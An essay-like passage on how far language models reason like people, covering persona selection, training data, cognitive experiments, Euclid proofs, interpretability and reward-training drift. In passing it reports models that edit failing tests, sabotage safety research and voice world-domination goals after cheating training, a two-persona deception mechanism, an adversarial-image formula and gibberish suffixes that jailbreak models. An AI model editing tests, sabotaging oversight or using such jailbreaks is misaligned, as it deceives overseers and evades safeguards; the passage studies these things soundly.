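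Comparing a language model to an actress works better for drunkenness, which makes people worse at predicting, than for reasoning. An actress can play a drunk while sober, but to play a chess champion in a real match she has to find strong moves. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a text that asks for 347 × 28 and begins a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model needs some way of multiplying, though its steps may differ from the writer's.

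The actress in the analogy had a mind of her own before she walked into the bar. A network starts as random numbers, so any performer separate from its roles would have to come from training. The analogy assumes such a performer and so can't show that one exists, though training might still produce a predictor unlike any of the people who wrote the text.

Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting internet text is a harder task than being a human, and that it would be surprising if a model solved it by thinking as humans do. For example, a reporter who writes that the US Senate passed a bill by 52 votes to 48 only has to copy the numbers, while a model that has read as far as "52 votes to" has to work out the 48 from the size of the Senate. But a person who had to guess the number would do the same subtraction, so a different task doesn't always require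 a different kind of reasoning.

### A model trained on alien text

A 2023 forum post, *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, describes a thought experiment about how much the training text matters. Suppose aliens train a network of the same design as our language models on their own internet. It might reason like the aliens, or it might predict alien text much as our models predict human text. If the two models work alike while people and aliens think differently, training on human text is not enough to make a model think like a human.

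The thought experiment doesn't show whether the two models would work alike. According to the post, people, aliens and both models might all think in similar ways. But the post also includes an example of different processes giving the same output. A computer translates a short program into machine code to run it, while a person can correctly predict what the program will print without doing so. Shared mistakes are weak evidence of similar reasoning, because a distracted person and a model may choose the same tempting wrong answer for different reasons.

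Readers discussed the same question in comments on a forum copy of *The persona selection model*, a post by Marks and colleagues. One expected a model trained on human text and a model trained on the writings of Klingons, the warlike aliens of *Star Trek*, to have more in common with each other than the first has with people. Both, the reader reasoned, would write a whole file of code without getting tired or bored, and both would start each session with no memory of the last except through notes. Another reader replied that a model trained on English can predict how a person would respond to a moral dilemma, whereas one trained on Klingon writings would have no information about humans.

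Both readers could be right. The two models might share their stamina and poor memory, but each would get its norms from the civilisation whose text it was trained on. Suppose alien programmers edit half of their failing tests and see nothing wrong with it. A model trained only on their code would propose editing a failing test about half the time, even if its network had the same design as our models' networks. The actions a model proposes therefore depend heavily on its training text, even if the way it works through them does not.

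### Training data and network design

Viteri argues in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* that training matters more than hardware or learning algorithm. One premise is that only a fairly small share of possible minds work well, so capable systems resemble each other. Image-recognition networks, for example, tend to develop similar detectors for curves. The other premise is that training data explains most of the remaining differences among capable systems. For example, reading about ancient Rome is a better way to predict what a chatbot will write about it than studying the numbers in the chatbot's network. Viteri concludes that an AI system whose training matched a human childhood in all the relevant respects would not be fundamentally alien.

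A commenter on the forum copy gave a more technical reason to think that data shapes what a network learns. A network trained on correctly labelled photographs can learn to label new ones. A network of the same design can also memorise photographs with randomly shuffled labels, but this doesn't help it label new ones. Since the design is the same in both cases, the difference in what the network learns must come from the data.

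Even if Viteri is right, his conclusion doesn't apply directly to language models. The childhood he imagines includes a loving family, peers to get along with and a wider society to join, while pretraining only gives a model text about such things. Viteri also concedes that even large pretrained models are "pretty alien", and suggests that a pretrained model with reinforcement learning added may be a better match for how people learn.

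His two premises are also in tension. He expects that if octopuses had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, they would have had reasonably human values by then. They would have needed factories, supply chains and a global economy to build computers, so they would have had to learn to cooperate on a huge scale. But they would have developed these values without any human data. If success alone produces human values, human text is not what makes a model human-like, and the alien-trained model would be human-like as well.

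Viteri acknowledges that he has not shown that large-scale cooperation requires human values, since a civilisation devoted to making paperclips might also cooperate well. The two DORAs give further reason for doubt, because they trained separately in Diplomacy and developed clashing conventions. Viteri also doesn't expect good values to arrive in time without help, and he predicts that AI "will become smart before it becomes wise".

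### Brains and networks as similar learners

Some people in online debates about AI make the stronger claim that language models are not alien at all. They argue that brains and language models learn from much the same data, learn by predicting what comes next, and approximate the same ideal method of updating beliefs on evidence. They conclude that two such learners will acquire similar internal functions.

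Critics object that this argument would also apply to an ideal predictor that nobody would call human. The standard example, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. It gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 100-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 110-bit one. It then predicts by combining what all these programs would produce next. No real computer could do this, but such a predictor could have the same data and aim as a person and would update its beliefs perfectly. It still would not predict as a person does, because people don't check every possible program to guess what a friend will say.

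Defenders answer that the ideal predictor would recreate human minds in full, so its text would in effect be theirs. But containing a simulated person doesn't make the whole system think like one, just as simulating a storm doesn't produce wind inside a weather computer.

The argument is stronger if there are only a few efficient ways to predict language. Brains and networks both have limited resources, unlike the ideal predictor, so they might use the same methods. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do, and even a close match in language processing might not extend to planning or choosing.

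The premise that language models and humans learn from similar data also needs qualifying. Karpathy points out in *The space of minds* that animal minds developed under pressure to keep a body alive and manage social life, which gave them strong drives for status and reproduction and emotions such as fear and disgust. A language model learns from text written by people with those drives. It can learn how people describe disgust, but it has never needed disgust to avoid eating rotten food.

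The brain comparison is more convincing as a reply to people who argue that language models don't really think because they are "just next-token predictors". Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that this dismissal needs further justification. The writer Scott Alexander gives a reason in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Many neuroscientists think that brains also learn largely by predicting their next sensory input. A mind also needn't think about whatever its training process rewarded. Evolution selected people for having children, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about children.

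Alexander also warns against judging a mind by its lowest-level machinery. To predict where a line of text will end, one Claude model tracks its position with spiral shapes in a six-dimensional space and rotates the shapes to compare numbers. Human brain cells that track a person's location seem to use similarly strange shapes, many-dimensional doughnuts. Yudkowsky and Soares never deny that models think, but they do deny that prediction leads to thinking in a human way. Finding strange mechanisms in both brains and models doesn't settle that question.

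### Choosing a character

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, accept that a network may be very different from the people it predicts. Using their persona selection model, they argue that this matters less than it seems, because users of a chatbot mostly deal with a character that the network produces. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's summary of their longer post, compares the assistant to Hamlet, whose psychology we can discuss even though he isn't real.

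A model learns many personas in pretraining because predicting text well requires representing characters' goals and beliefs. Post-training then raises the probability of versions of the assistant that would have given the answers developers reward, and lowers the probability of the others. If this is mostly what post-training does, we can predict a chatbot's behaviour by asking what its character would do.

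Marks and colleagues compare post-training to updating beliefs on evidence. In the simplest form of this idea,

new probability of a persona ∝ old probability × chance that the persona would give this answer

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a model starts with a 95% probability that the assistant is a conscientious programmer and 5% that it is a cheat. Developers then train it on an example in which the assistant edits a failing test. If a conscientious programmer would do this 1% of the time and a cheat 50%, the products are 0.0095 and 0.025, and the probability of the cheat rises to about 72%. If the instructions had asked for the edit, both characters would have been about equally likely to make it, and the probability would have stayed near 5%. Real training changes a network gradually and doesn't follow the formula exactly, but the example shows why one bad habit might bring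 others with it.

Anthropic found that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. These effects disappeared when the instructions explicitly asked for cheating. Marks and colleagues describe another experiment, in which researchers trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds. It began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying, for instance, that the United States had 38 states. A person who used those names might well have lived then, though nothing about birds implies that period.

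Studies of models' internals also suggest that post-training mostly reuses what models learned in pretraining. In one study, fewer than 1% of the features that researchers identified were specific to the post-trained model. Marks and colleagues caution that features from pretraining may be easier to recognise, which would make the evidence for their view look stronger than it is.

A commenter on the forum copy objected that the persona selection model could have explained the opposite results just as well. In one experiment, training a model to write insecure code made it express a wish to harm people. If the trained model had stayed friendly, supporters could have said that most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know better. A co-author of the post replied that the training examples were too blatant for that explanation, estimating that about one in six gave every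 user of a computer full access to a file when nobody had asked for it. The commenter answered that careless programmers do that too, but admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away. Predictions made before an experiment would be better evidence than explanations made afterwards.

A persona also doesn't have to be human. Training data includes plenty of science fiction, and the assistant is an AI. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with text about hiding a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was "making paperclips", a stock example in stories and essays about dangerous AI. A person would be unlikely to have that goal, so a model's behaviour can be outside the range of real people and still come straight from human writing.

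### Whether anything behind the character has aims

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the assistant character explains everything a chatbot does. At one extreme is the Shoggoth view, that the network only play-acts the assistant for its own ends. At the other, the network is like an operating system running a simulation. Its inner workings may be strange, but only the simulated character has goals.

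They also describe a possibility in between, in which a simple mechanism determines which character the model plays. Suppose developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play Alice, who knows about the Games and lies. Or it might usually play Alice but switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. In that case no character lies, because Bob doesn't know about the Games, but the system as a whole still deceives the user in a way that studying only Alice and Bob would not reveal.

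Marks and colleagues found evidence against both extremes. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it continued the text as part of a data file, much as a model with only pretraining might. A network with its own steady goals would presumably show some sign of them there. But they also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message about a coin toss, in which heads meant the assistant would get a dice problem and tails meant it would have to write a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many such pairs of tasks, the model before post-training gave the two sides roughly equal chances.

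The assistant's preferences had affected text that wasn't the assistant's. The Shoggoth view explains this by saying that the network itself has acquired those preferences, while the operating-system view says that the character's traits have spread to other text. Marks and colleagues don't think the result shows which view is right, and the preference was a decent one anyway.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a model that spoke only kind words would be performing, and that "it wouldn't be real". That may be true of feelings, but which actions a system considers depends more on whether it ever stops performing. A network that always plays a conscientious programmer will not tamper with tests, whether or not it has any feelings about them.

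### Imitated habits and useful habits

The two sides differ most over situations that human text barely covers. In *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*, Mukherjee and Chang (2024) distinguish two ways a system might come to use a mental shortcut. A system that absorbed the shortcut by imitating people should use it everywhere, even where it doesn't help, while one that learned that the shortcut saves effort should use it when resources are short and drop it when accuracy matters.

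Mukherjee and Chang tested a language model on the Linda problem, in which many people judge it more likely that a woman is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. With only the name changed, the model avoided the mistake in all 100 trials. In new versions, it read a paragraph about an interest and judged whether the writer more probably had a particular job, or had both the job and the interest. It made the mistake in 73% of trials with one wording and 96% with another. Mukherjee and Chang infer that the model had memorised the answer to the famous puzzle and otherwise imitated people. In a guessing game, models calculated thoroughly when they could and switched to simple rules when the load became too heavy, which looks more like a useful shortcut than imitation. Newer models may behave differently.

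The same distinction applies to norms. Suppose thousands of copies of a model maintain a company's software overnight and nobody will ever read the code. If the model leaves tests alone because it imitates programmers, it should continue to leave them alone, and it might even keep a faulty test because the programmers it learned from were timid. If it leaves them alone because reviewers used to catch edited tests, it may start editing them once nobody reviews its work. The persona selection model predicts that a conscientious character will stay conscientious without review. On the Shoggoth view, good behaviour under review is much weaker evidence of how the model will behave without it.

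Pretraining alone can't separate imitated habits from useful ones, because every human habit helps predict human text. If a writer is about to make a common mistake, a model scores better by predicting the mistake than by correcting it. When developers start to reward something other than prediction, such as passing tests, an imitated habit may no longer be useful.

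## How do language models compare with people in judgements, concepts and errors?

Arguments about training can't settle how closely a model's reasoning resembles a person's, so researchers also give models and people the same tasks.

### First answers

When Bear and colleagues asked people for the first number that came to mind, the answers tended to fall between what is common and what is ideal. In *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models do the same. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, three questions in separate conversations: the average number of hours of television a person watches in a day, the ideal number, and simply the number a person watches. They checked whether the answer to the third question fell on the ideal side of the average.

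In a test of 36 quantities, most of them from the human study, GPT-4's answers leaned towards the ideal for 24. Chance would produce a result at least this lopsided about 3% of the time (p = 0.033). But many of the answers make no sense. GPT-4 gave 3.7 as the number of calories a person eats in a day, and 25 of the 36 answers were between 2 and 4. If a model's answer to everything is about 3, it will seem to lean towards the ideal whenever the average is well above 3 and the ideal is zero.

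A larger test covered 500 quantities in ten areas of life. GPT-4's answers leaned towards the ideal for 304 of the 444 quantities with usable answers (68%). Nearly all of the other models also leaned that way more often than chance would explain. When GPT-4 played a doctor estimating recovery times, its answers leaned towards the ideal for 26 of 35 sets of symptoms, and the ideal was usually a faster recovery than average.

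Sivaprasad and colleagues also adapted Bear's experiment with an invented hobby. They showed GPT-4 the hours that 100 people spent "glubbing", with a grade beside each number. The average was always about 45. GPT-4's picks averaged 46.7 when high numbers had the best grades, 36.5 when low numbers did, and 45.0 when numbers near the middle did. It reported the average correctly each time, so it hadn't misread the data. In the human version, the first numbers to come to mind were further from the average, especially when high numbers had the best grades. They averaged about 60 in that case and 34 when low numbers had the best grades.

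A system can lean towards the ideal without having had an upbringing. A likely source of the lean in language models is their training text, because people who write about how much television others watch already mix the usual with the desirable. Post-training isn't the main source, since one large Llama model leaned towards the ideal for 73% of quantities before post-training and 78% after.

GPT-4's ideals were stricter than people's. It gave an ideal of zero for 19 of the 36 quantities in the first test, whereas people's average ideal was zero for only one. For example, people's average ideal for the share of high-school students who drink underage was about 14%, while GPT-4's was zero. Sivaprasad and colleagues also report that how far people leaned was uncorrelated with how far GPT-4 did across these quantities (−0.02). That correlation appears to rest on the same answers as the 3.7-calorie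 figure, so it is poor evidence that GPT-4's values differ from people's.

### Listing options and choosing among them

A model that works as an agent often lists several options and then picks one. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied both steps using choices with no right answer. Five models had to choose between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities. Each model made 20,000 comparisons for each kind of item, covering 200 pairs in both orders with 50 wordings of the question.

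The models had strong and odd preferences. They chose the larger number 70% to 79% of the time, and most of them favoured prime numbers and names that begin with a vowel. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever name came first 82% of the time. Rewording the question strengthened or weakened these preferences, often for no reason that Blumer and colleagues could identify.

When models made up lists of cities, they tended to name several from one category before moving to another, such as cities named after seasons and then cities named after compass directions. People asked to list animals do something similar, naming a few pets and then a few farm animals. This grouping affected which city the models later chose. They generally preferred cities from categories that came later in the list, but some preferred the earlier cities within a category. If the same happens when models list ways to repair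 a program, their choice may depend partly on where an option appeared in the list.

The results include no comparison group of people, so they don't show that these preferences are outside the human range. Order also influences people, and many people have a favourite number.

### Predicting what people choose

Some models can predict human choices very well. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues describe Centaur, a Llama model trained further on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people whose data was not used in its training better than psychologists' specialised models did. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task.

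Critics argued that good predictions don't make Centaur a model of how people think. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested its memory and found that it could repeat 256 digits, while people can usually repeat about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the description of a task with an instruction to always give the same answer. Centaur often still predicted people's choices in the original task, which suggests that it relied more on patterns in the data than on the instructions.

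Centaur is also a special case because its developers trained it to match people's choices. It shows that a network can learn to imitate human decisions closely, but ordinary chatbots may decide quite differently.

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), by Priyanka Kargupta and colleagues, compared more than 170,000 samples of models' reasoning with 54 recordings of people thinking aloud. People more often broke a problem into parts, broke those into smaller parts, and checked their own progress, while models more often moved straight from one step to the next. The difference was greatest on loosely defined problems, such as dilemmas. Prompts that suggested a better structure improved some models' results, so those models could reason in other ways but didn't by default.

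The human sample was tiny, and neither kind of record is complete. People leave things out when they think aloud, and a model's chain of thought may not describe how it reached its answer.

### Proving Euclid again

In mathematics, people and models can prove the same statement. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek textbook that builds up geometry from definitions and basic assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. The models received each statement and the earlier results they could cite, but not Euclid's proof, though it was almost certainly in their pretraining data.

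Li and colleagues compared two proofs by dividing the number of results both cite by the number at least one cites. If one proof cites A, B and C and the other cites B, C and D, they share two results out of four and score 0.5. Two Opus proofs of the same proposition scored 0.68 on average, while an Opus proof and Euclid's scored 0.37.

The models built more of each proof from definitions and basic assumptions than Euclid did. These made up about 40% of Opus's citations, compared with 13% of Euclid's. For one proposition about proportions, Euclid argues by contradiction from three earlier theorems. The AI proof checks the claim directly from the definition of proportion, so the two proofs have no citations in common. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems made almost no difference.

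Li and colleagues suggest that mathematicians prove theorems partly to save effort later, and so want to use the ones they have proved, whereas a model treats everything it may cite as equally available.

Opus's proofs differed from Euclid's mostly in level of detail. An AI judge, whose work two human experts partly checked, classified 68% of them as following Euclid's route in finer or coarser steps. Another 5% cited exactly the same results as Euclid, and 27% took a different route. Fable 5.1 took a different route for 7% of propositions and GPT-6 Astra for 35%. Opus and GPT-6 Astra took a different route more often when Euclid's proof was long.

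The study has only one human version of each proof, so it can't show whether another geometer would differ from Euclid as much as Opus does. Euclid also left many basic assumptions unstated, whereas the models had to list everything they used. This can't explain the whole difference, because the models still cited earlier theorems than Euclid did when Li and colleagues excluded definitions and assumptions.

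Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, found a related difference in proofs written for a computer to check. A mathematician can shorten a proof by proving a small result once and reusing it. AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the compression available to them, compared with 73% for mathlib, a large library of human mathematics. Among proofs that used no automatic tools, the figures were 55% for AI and 86% for mathlib.

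### Research mathematics

Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, compared AI and human writing about 11 research problems. The human texts were 58 papers on problems that AI systems later solved or advanced. Ding matched texts of similar length and scored them with classifiers trained on other papers, including one that distinguished papers about methods from announcements of results.

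The AI texts focused more on settling the problem and connecting different fields, while the human papers focused more on methods, limits and questions for future work. These differences were large, ranging from 0.7 to 1.2 standard deviations of the human scores. The texts did not clearly differ in how general they were.

These are differences between write-ups, and a mathematician's published paper also leaves out most of the thinking behind it. The human papers also came first, when the problems were still open, so they would naturally discuss open questions more and claim solutions less. Five of the problems had only one human paper. Most importantly, the main analysis relied on structured summaries of the AI work. When Ding used the complete AI texts available for five problems, the differences were in the same direction, but most were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The gap in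 emphasis on settling the problem shrank from 1.01 to 0.05.

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) drew on his experience of the results and of working with models. Writing in August 2026, just after OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems, he noticed that the most famous AI results up to then were nearly all examples or counterexamples, meaning objects with some surprising property.

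Gowers doubts that models have a special talent for finding counterexamples. He thinks their advantages are wide knowledge and speed, which let them try many ideas until one works. This helps with methods such as running through standard objects or choosing one at random. It is less useful for methods such as making a guess, working out why it fails and improving it, which require a sense of whether an approach is making progress.

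Gowers calls a mathematician's sense of which approaches are promising a "nose". A search for a proof branches at every step, and a person can follow only a few branches, so mathematicians learn to drop unpromising ones early. When Gowers discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often offered to reduce the problem to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but no longer did after five reductions without progress. Published proofs may not teach a nose, since they leave out the failed attempts. A system that searches quickly also needs one less. In the simulations by Morris and colleagues, considering only a few actions made sense because each one took time to consider.

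Gowers expected models to improve quickly and did not rule out their developing a sense for which approaches are promising within a year or two. His suggestion about how models search is hard to test, because a proof doesn't show how many failed attempts came before it.

The 2026 results include options that people had neglected. The unit-distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart when you place a given number of points on a plane. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about it. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, so they could clearly follow it. Like AlphaGo's unusual moves, it was alien only in the mild sense that people had neglected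 the approach.

The essay *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), on Schneier's website, says that many AI advances apply known techniques that experts either didn't know or didn't think of using. Only an expert who knew the technique but didn't think of using it resembles the programmer who never thinks of editing a test. An expert who didn't know it may have lacked the time to read about another field, and a model that has read about every field could do better even if it had human habits.

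### How a model adds

Looking inside a model can reveal steps that its text doesn't mention. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two processes running in parallel. One estimated that the answer was around 92. The other worked out the last digit exactly, using a pattern that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 and indicates that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

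When asked how it had got the answer, the model gave the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations and to add through whatever adjustments to the network improved its predictions, and nothing in pretraining required its explanation to match how it actually added.

People's explanations can be wrong too. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked why. The model's method is also fairly familiar, since someone checking a bill might estimate the total and then look at the last digit. The network is unusual in that it does both at once and neither process involves carrying.

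### Whether models share our concepts

Models group everyday objects much as people do. In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues gave models sets of three objects and asked which was the odd one out. The researchers used 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects to work out 66 dimensions that explained the choices. Most of these dimensions had an obvious meaning, such as being an animal or being food, and people's choices in the same task produce similar ones.

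Chen Shani and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, found that language models sorted things into roughly human categories but captured less of people's sense of which members are typical. Most people think a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, for example.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, argues that capable networks are converging on shared representations because they are all learning about the same world. To test this, the researchers compared models trained on images with models trained only on text. For each captioned picture, they found which other items each model placed nearest and counted how many the two models shared. Better language models agreed more with the image models.

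The best agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is well above chance, since two unrelated models would share about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours among a thousand items, but it leaves plenty of room for differences. Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger networks can score higher on such measures just because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though models still matched on which items were close together.

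Another objection is that networks can produce the same output with very different internal organisation. In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked, and the other came from ordinary training. Changing a single number in the first network could open and close the skull's mouth, whereas changing one in the second usually distorted the picture. The first network contained something like the concept of a mouth, which the second apparently lacked.

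Even if models converged fully on the same concepts, those concepts might not be human, just as the three sets of Opus proofs resembled each other and not human proofs. Models also learn from human photographs and sentences, so similar concepts might come from the data rather than from the world.

### Errors

Language models make some of the same errors as people. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found in 2022 that both are more likely to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is believable. An example is "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers", where the conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises.

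Other errors look nothing like human ones. The best-known come from adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool an image classifier. The attacker works out whether raising or lowering each colour value in the image would make the correct label less likely, then shifts all the values by a tiny amount in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L)

In this formula, x is the original image, x′ is the altered one and ε is how much each value shifts. L measures how wrong the classifier is, ∇L lists how L would change if each value rose slightly, and "sign" keeps only the direction of each change. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 values. If each shift changes the classifier's score by 0.0001, together they change it by about 15. In a 2014 example by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, a classifier was 58% confident that a photograph showed a panda. After a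 change too small for people to notice, the classifier was 99% confident that it showed a gibbon.

Adversarial images also give some of the best evidence that networks use concepts people lack. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so that a classifier mislabelled them, then trained a new classifier on these photographs with the wrong labels. A person looking at the training set would see dogs labelled as cats. The new classifier still recognised ordinary photographs far better than chance. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary photographs, though people can't see them.

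Image alterations that mislead classifiers can also slightly influence people. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two slightly altered copies of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. One copy had been altered to make a classifier label it a cat, and people chose that copy slightly more often than chance. The effect is far weaker in people than in machines, but it suggests that both share some sensitivity to these alterations.

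In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of near-gibberish that, when added to the end of a prompt, made language models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Strings found using one model often worked on others. A person reading the same prompt would see only a request followed by nonsense.

How difficult people find a task is also an unreliable guide to where models fail. Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that the models of the time made more mistakes on questions that people find harder, but were not reliable even on the easiest ones. You would trust an accountant who handles complicated tax returns to add up a short bill, but these models could fail at easy tasks even when they succeeded at hard ones.

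A language model's accuracy can depend on how likely the wording of the correct answer is, even when the wording doesn't change the steps needed to reach it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 decode messages in which each letter was shifted along the alphabet. It got 51% right when the decoded message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. A person who shifts letters one at a time would find both about equally easy, though someone who guesses ahead would also do better on likely sentences.

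In newer evidence from Euclid's propositions, the models' errors look more human. Experts confirmed errors in 26 of Opus's 1,395 first attempts, mostly on propositions that are also hard for people. Euclid's proofs of these propositions averaged 755 words, compared with 153 for those where Opus cited exactly the same results as Euclid. Opus did not get any proposition wrong in all three runs, and Li and colleagues found no errors by Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra in their checks.

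### Likeness and difference by kind

| Kind | Where models resemble people | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Options | First answers lean towards the ideal | Ideals are often stricter, and models try neglected techniques from distant fields |
| Judgements | A model trained on human choices can predict new ones | The same model remembers far more digits than people can |
| Concepts | Models group everyday objects in similar ways | They have a weaker sense of what is typical, and image classifiers use patterns people can't see |
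| Steps | Most proofs of Euclid's propositions follow a human route | Proofs rely more on basics, and addition runs in parallel without carrying |
| Errors | Believable conclusions make bad arguments more persuasive | Tiny changes to an image can mislead a classifier, and older language models failed on some very easy questions |

The table has no row for motives, because none of these experiments tested what a model was trying to achieve.

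The entries on concepts and steps probably make models look more human than they are, since researchers report the mechanisms they can recognise. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Addition was one of the successes, perhaps because estimating a sum and finding its last digit are familiar steps. The entries on errors have the opposite bias, because strange mistakes, such as labelling a panda as a gibbon, get more attention than ordinary ones, such as forgetting to carry the one.

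## Does training by reward make a model's reasoning less human?

Pretraining ties a language model to human writing, because it penalises the model for every word it fails to predict. In later training by reward, the score can depend only on the model's final answer. Suppose one model writes "2024 is divisible by four, so February has 29 days" and another writes "feb leap leap ok 29", and both then submit the same fix to the calendar code. If the reward depends only on whether the code passes its tests, both models get the same reward.

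### What a reward for the answer leaves free

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, state this formally. Call the question x, the working z and the correct answer y. The model's expected reward on the question is its chance of answering correctly, which is

P(y | x) = sum over all z of P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

Training by reward can move probability from one working to another without changing this sum, provided both lead to the right answer equally often. Supervised training, which teaches a model from worked examples, penalises it by −ln P(z, y | x), which depends on the working as well as the answer. If the model gives a person's worked example a probability of one in a million, the penalty is about 13.8, however reliably the model reaches the right answer through other workings.

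Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's output. They prove that drift has no upper limit if training only has to keep the reward from falling, but that it does have one under supervised training. This shows that reward training allows drift, but not that drift will happen, since a model that starts out writing like a person may face little pressure to change.

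Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the highest reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift covers answers as well as working, so the proof doesn't show that the best models must become unreadable. Suppose people get a question right 80% of the time. A model that always explained itself in clear English and never got the question wrong would have infinite drift, because it would assign zero probability to the wrong answers people give. They accept that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers, but reply that if a model writes the faulty working people write and then gives the right answer, the working no longer means what it used to. However, a model could instead learn to write, in ordinary English, a sound argument that people rarely find.

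Their experiments give more direct evidence about the models' reasoning. On tasks the models couldn't already do, they drifted more under reward training than under supervised training. Separate training runs also produced different ways of writing, even with the same starting model and data, much as the two DORAs developed different conventions in Diplomacy.

### Predicting people before and after post-training

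In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested whether post-training makes models worse at predicting what people do. They collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. In one experiment, participants saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key for real words and another for invented ones. For each transcript, a model assigned a probability to every response the participant made.

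The score for a response is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave it, so lower is better. A response with a probability of 50% scores 0.69, and one with a probability of 10% scores 2.30. The best model, the pretrained Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 1.557, which corresponds to a probability of about 21%.

Binz and colleagues compared pretrained and post-trained versions of models from three families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo. The pretrained version predicted people's behavior better in almost every comparison, but the differences were slight. They were measured by Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by how much individual scores vary. The difference was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to process images, all below the 0.2 that psychologists usually call a small effect. In the Qwen family, the effect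 of instruction training grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations, even as the pretrained models got better at predicting people's behavior.

Overconfidence alone doesn't explain this, because the post-trained models also picked the most common response less often. A model that always gives 99% to the likeliest response scores badly whenever someone does something else, but it would still pick the most common response as often as before. Post-training can also improve predictions, depending on what developers train for. Centaur, which learned from people's choices in experiments, predicted behaviour better than its starting model on tasks outside its training (d = 0.28).

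Older evidence points the other way. In *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen compared three versions of GPT-3 on tests of grammar and knowledge of everyday events. They found that training on human ratings made the model respond more like people. Binz and colleagues found some of their largest drops in human-likeness on language tasks, so the effect may have reversed as post-training methods changed.

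*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports that post-training also moved models' writing style away from ordinary human text. It compares how pretrained and post-trained models continued the same opening passages.

### Human habits and human norms

A model loses nothing valuable if it stops making typical human programming mistakes, such as forgetting that 1900 was not a leap year. Losing a human norm, such as the one against editing tests, would be worse. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites human mental shortcuts, which would make a model less human but no less principled.

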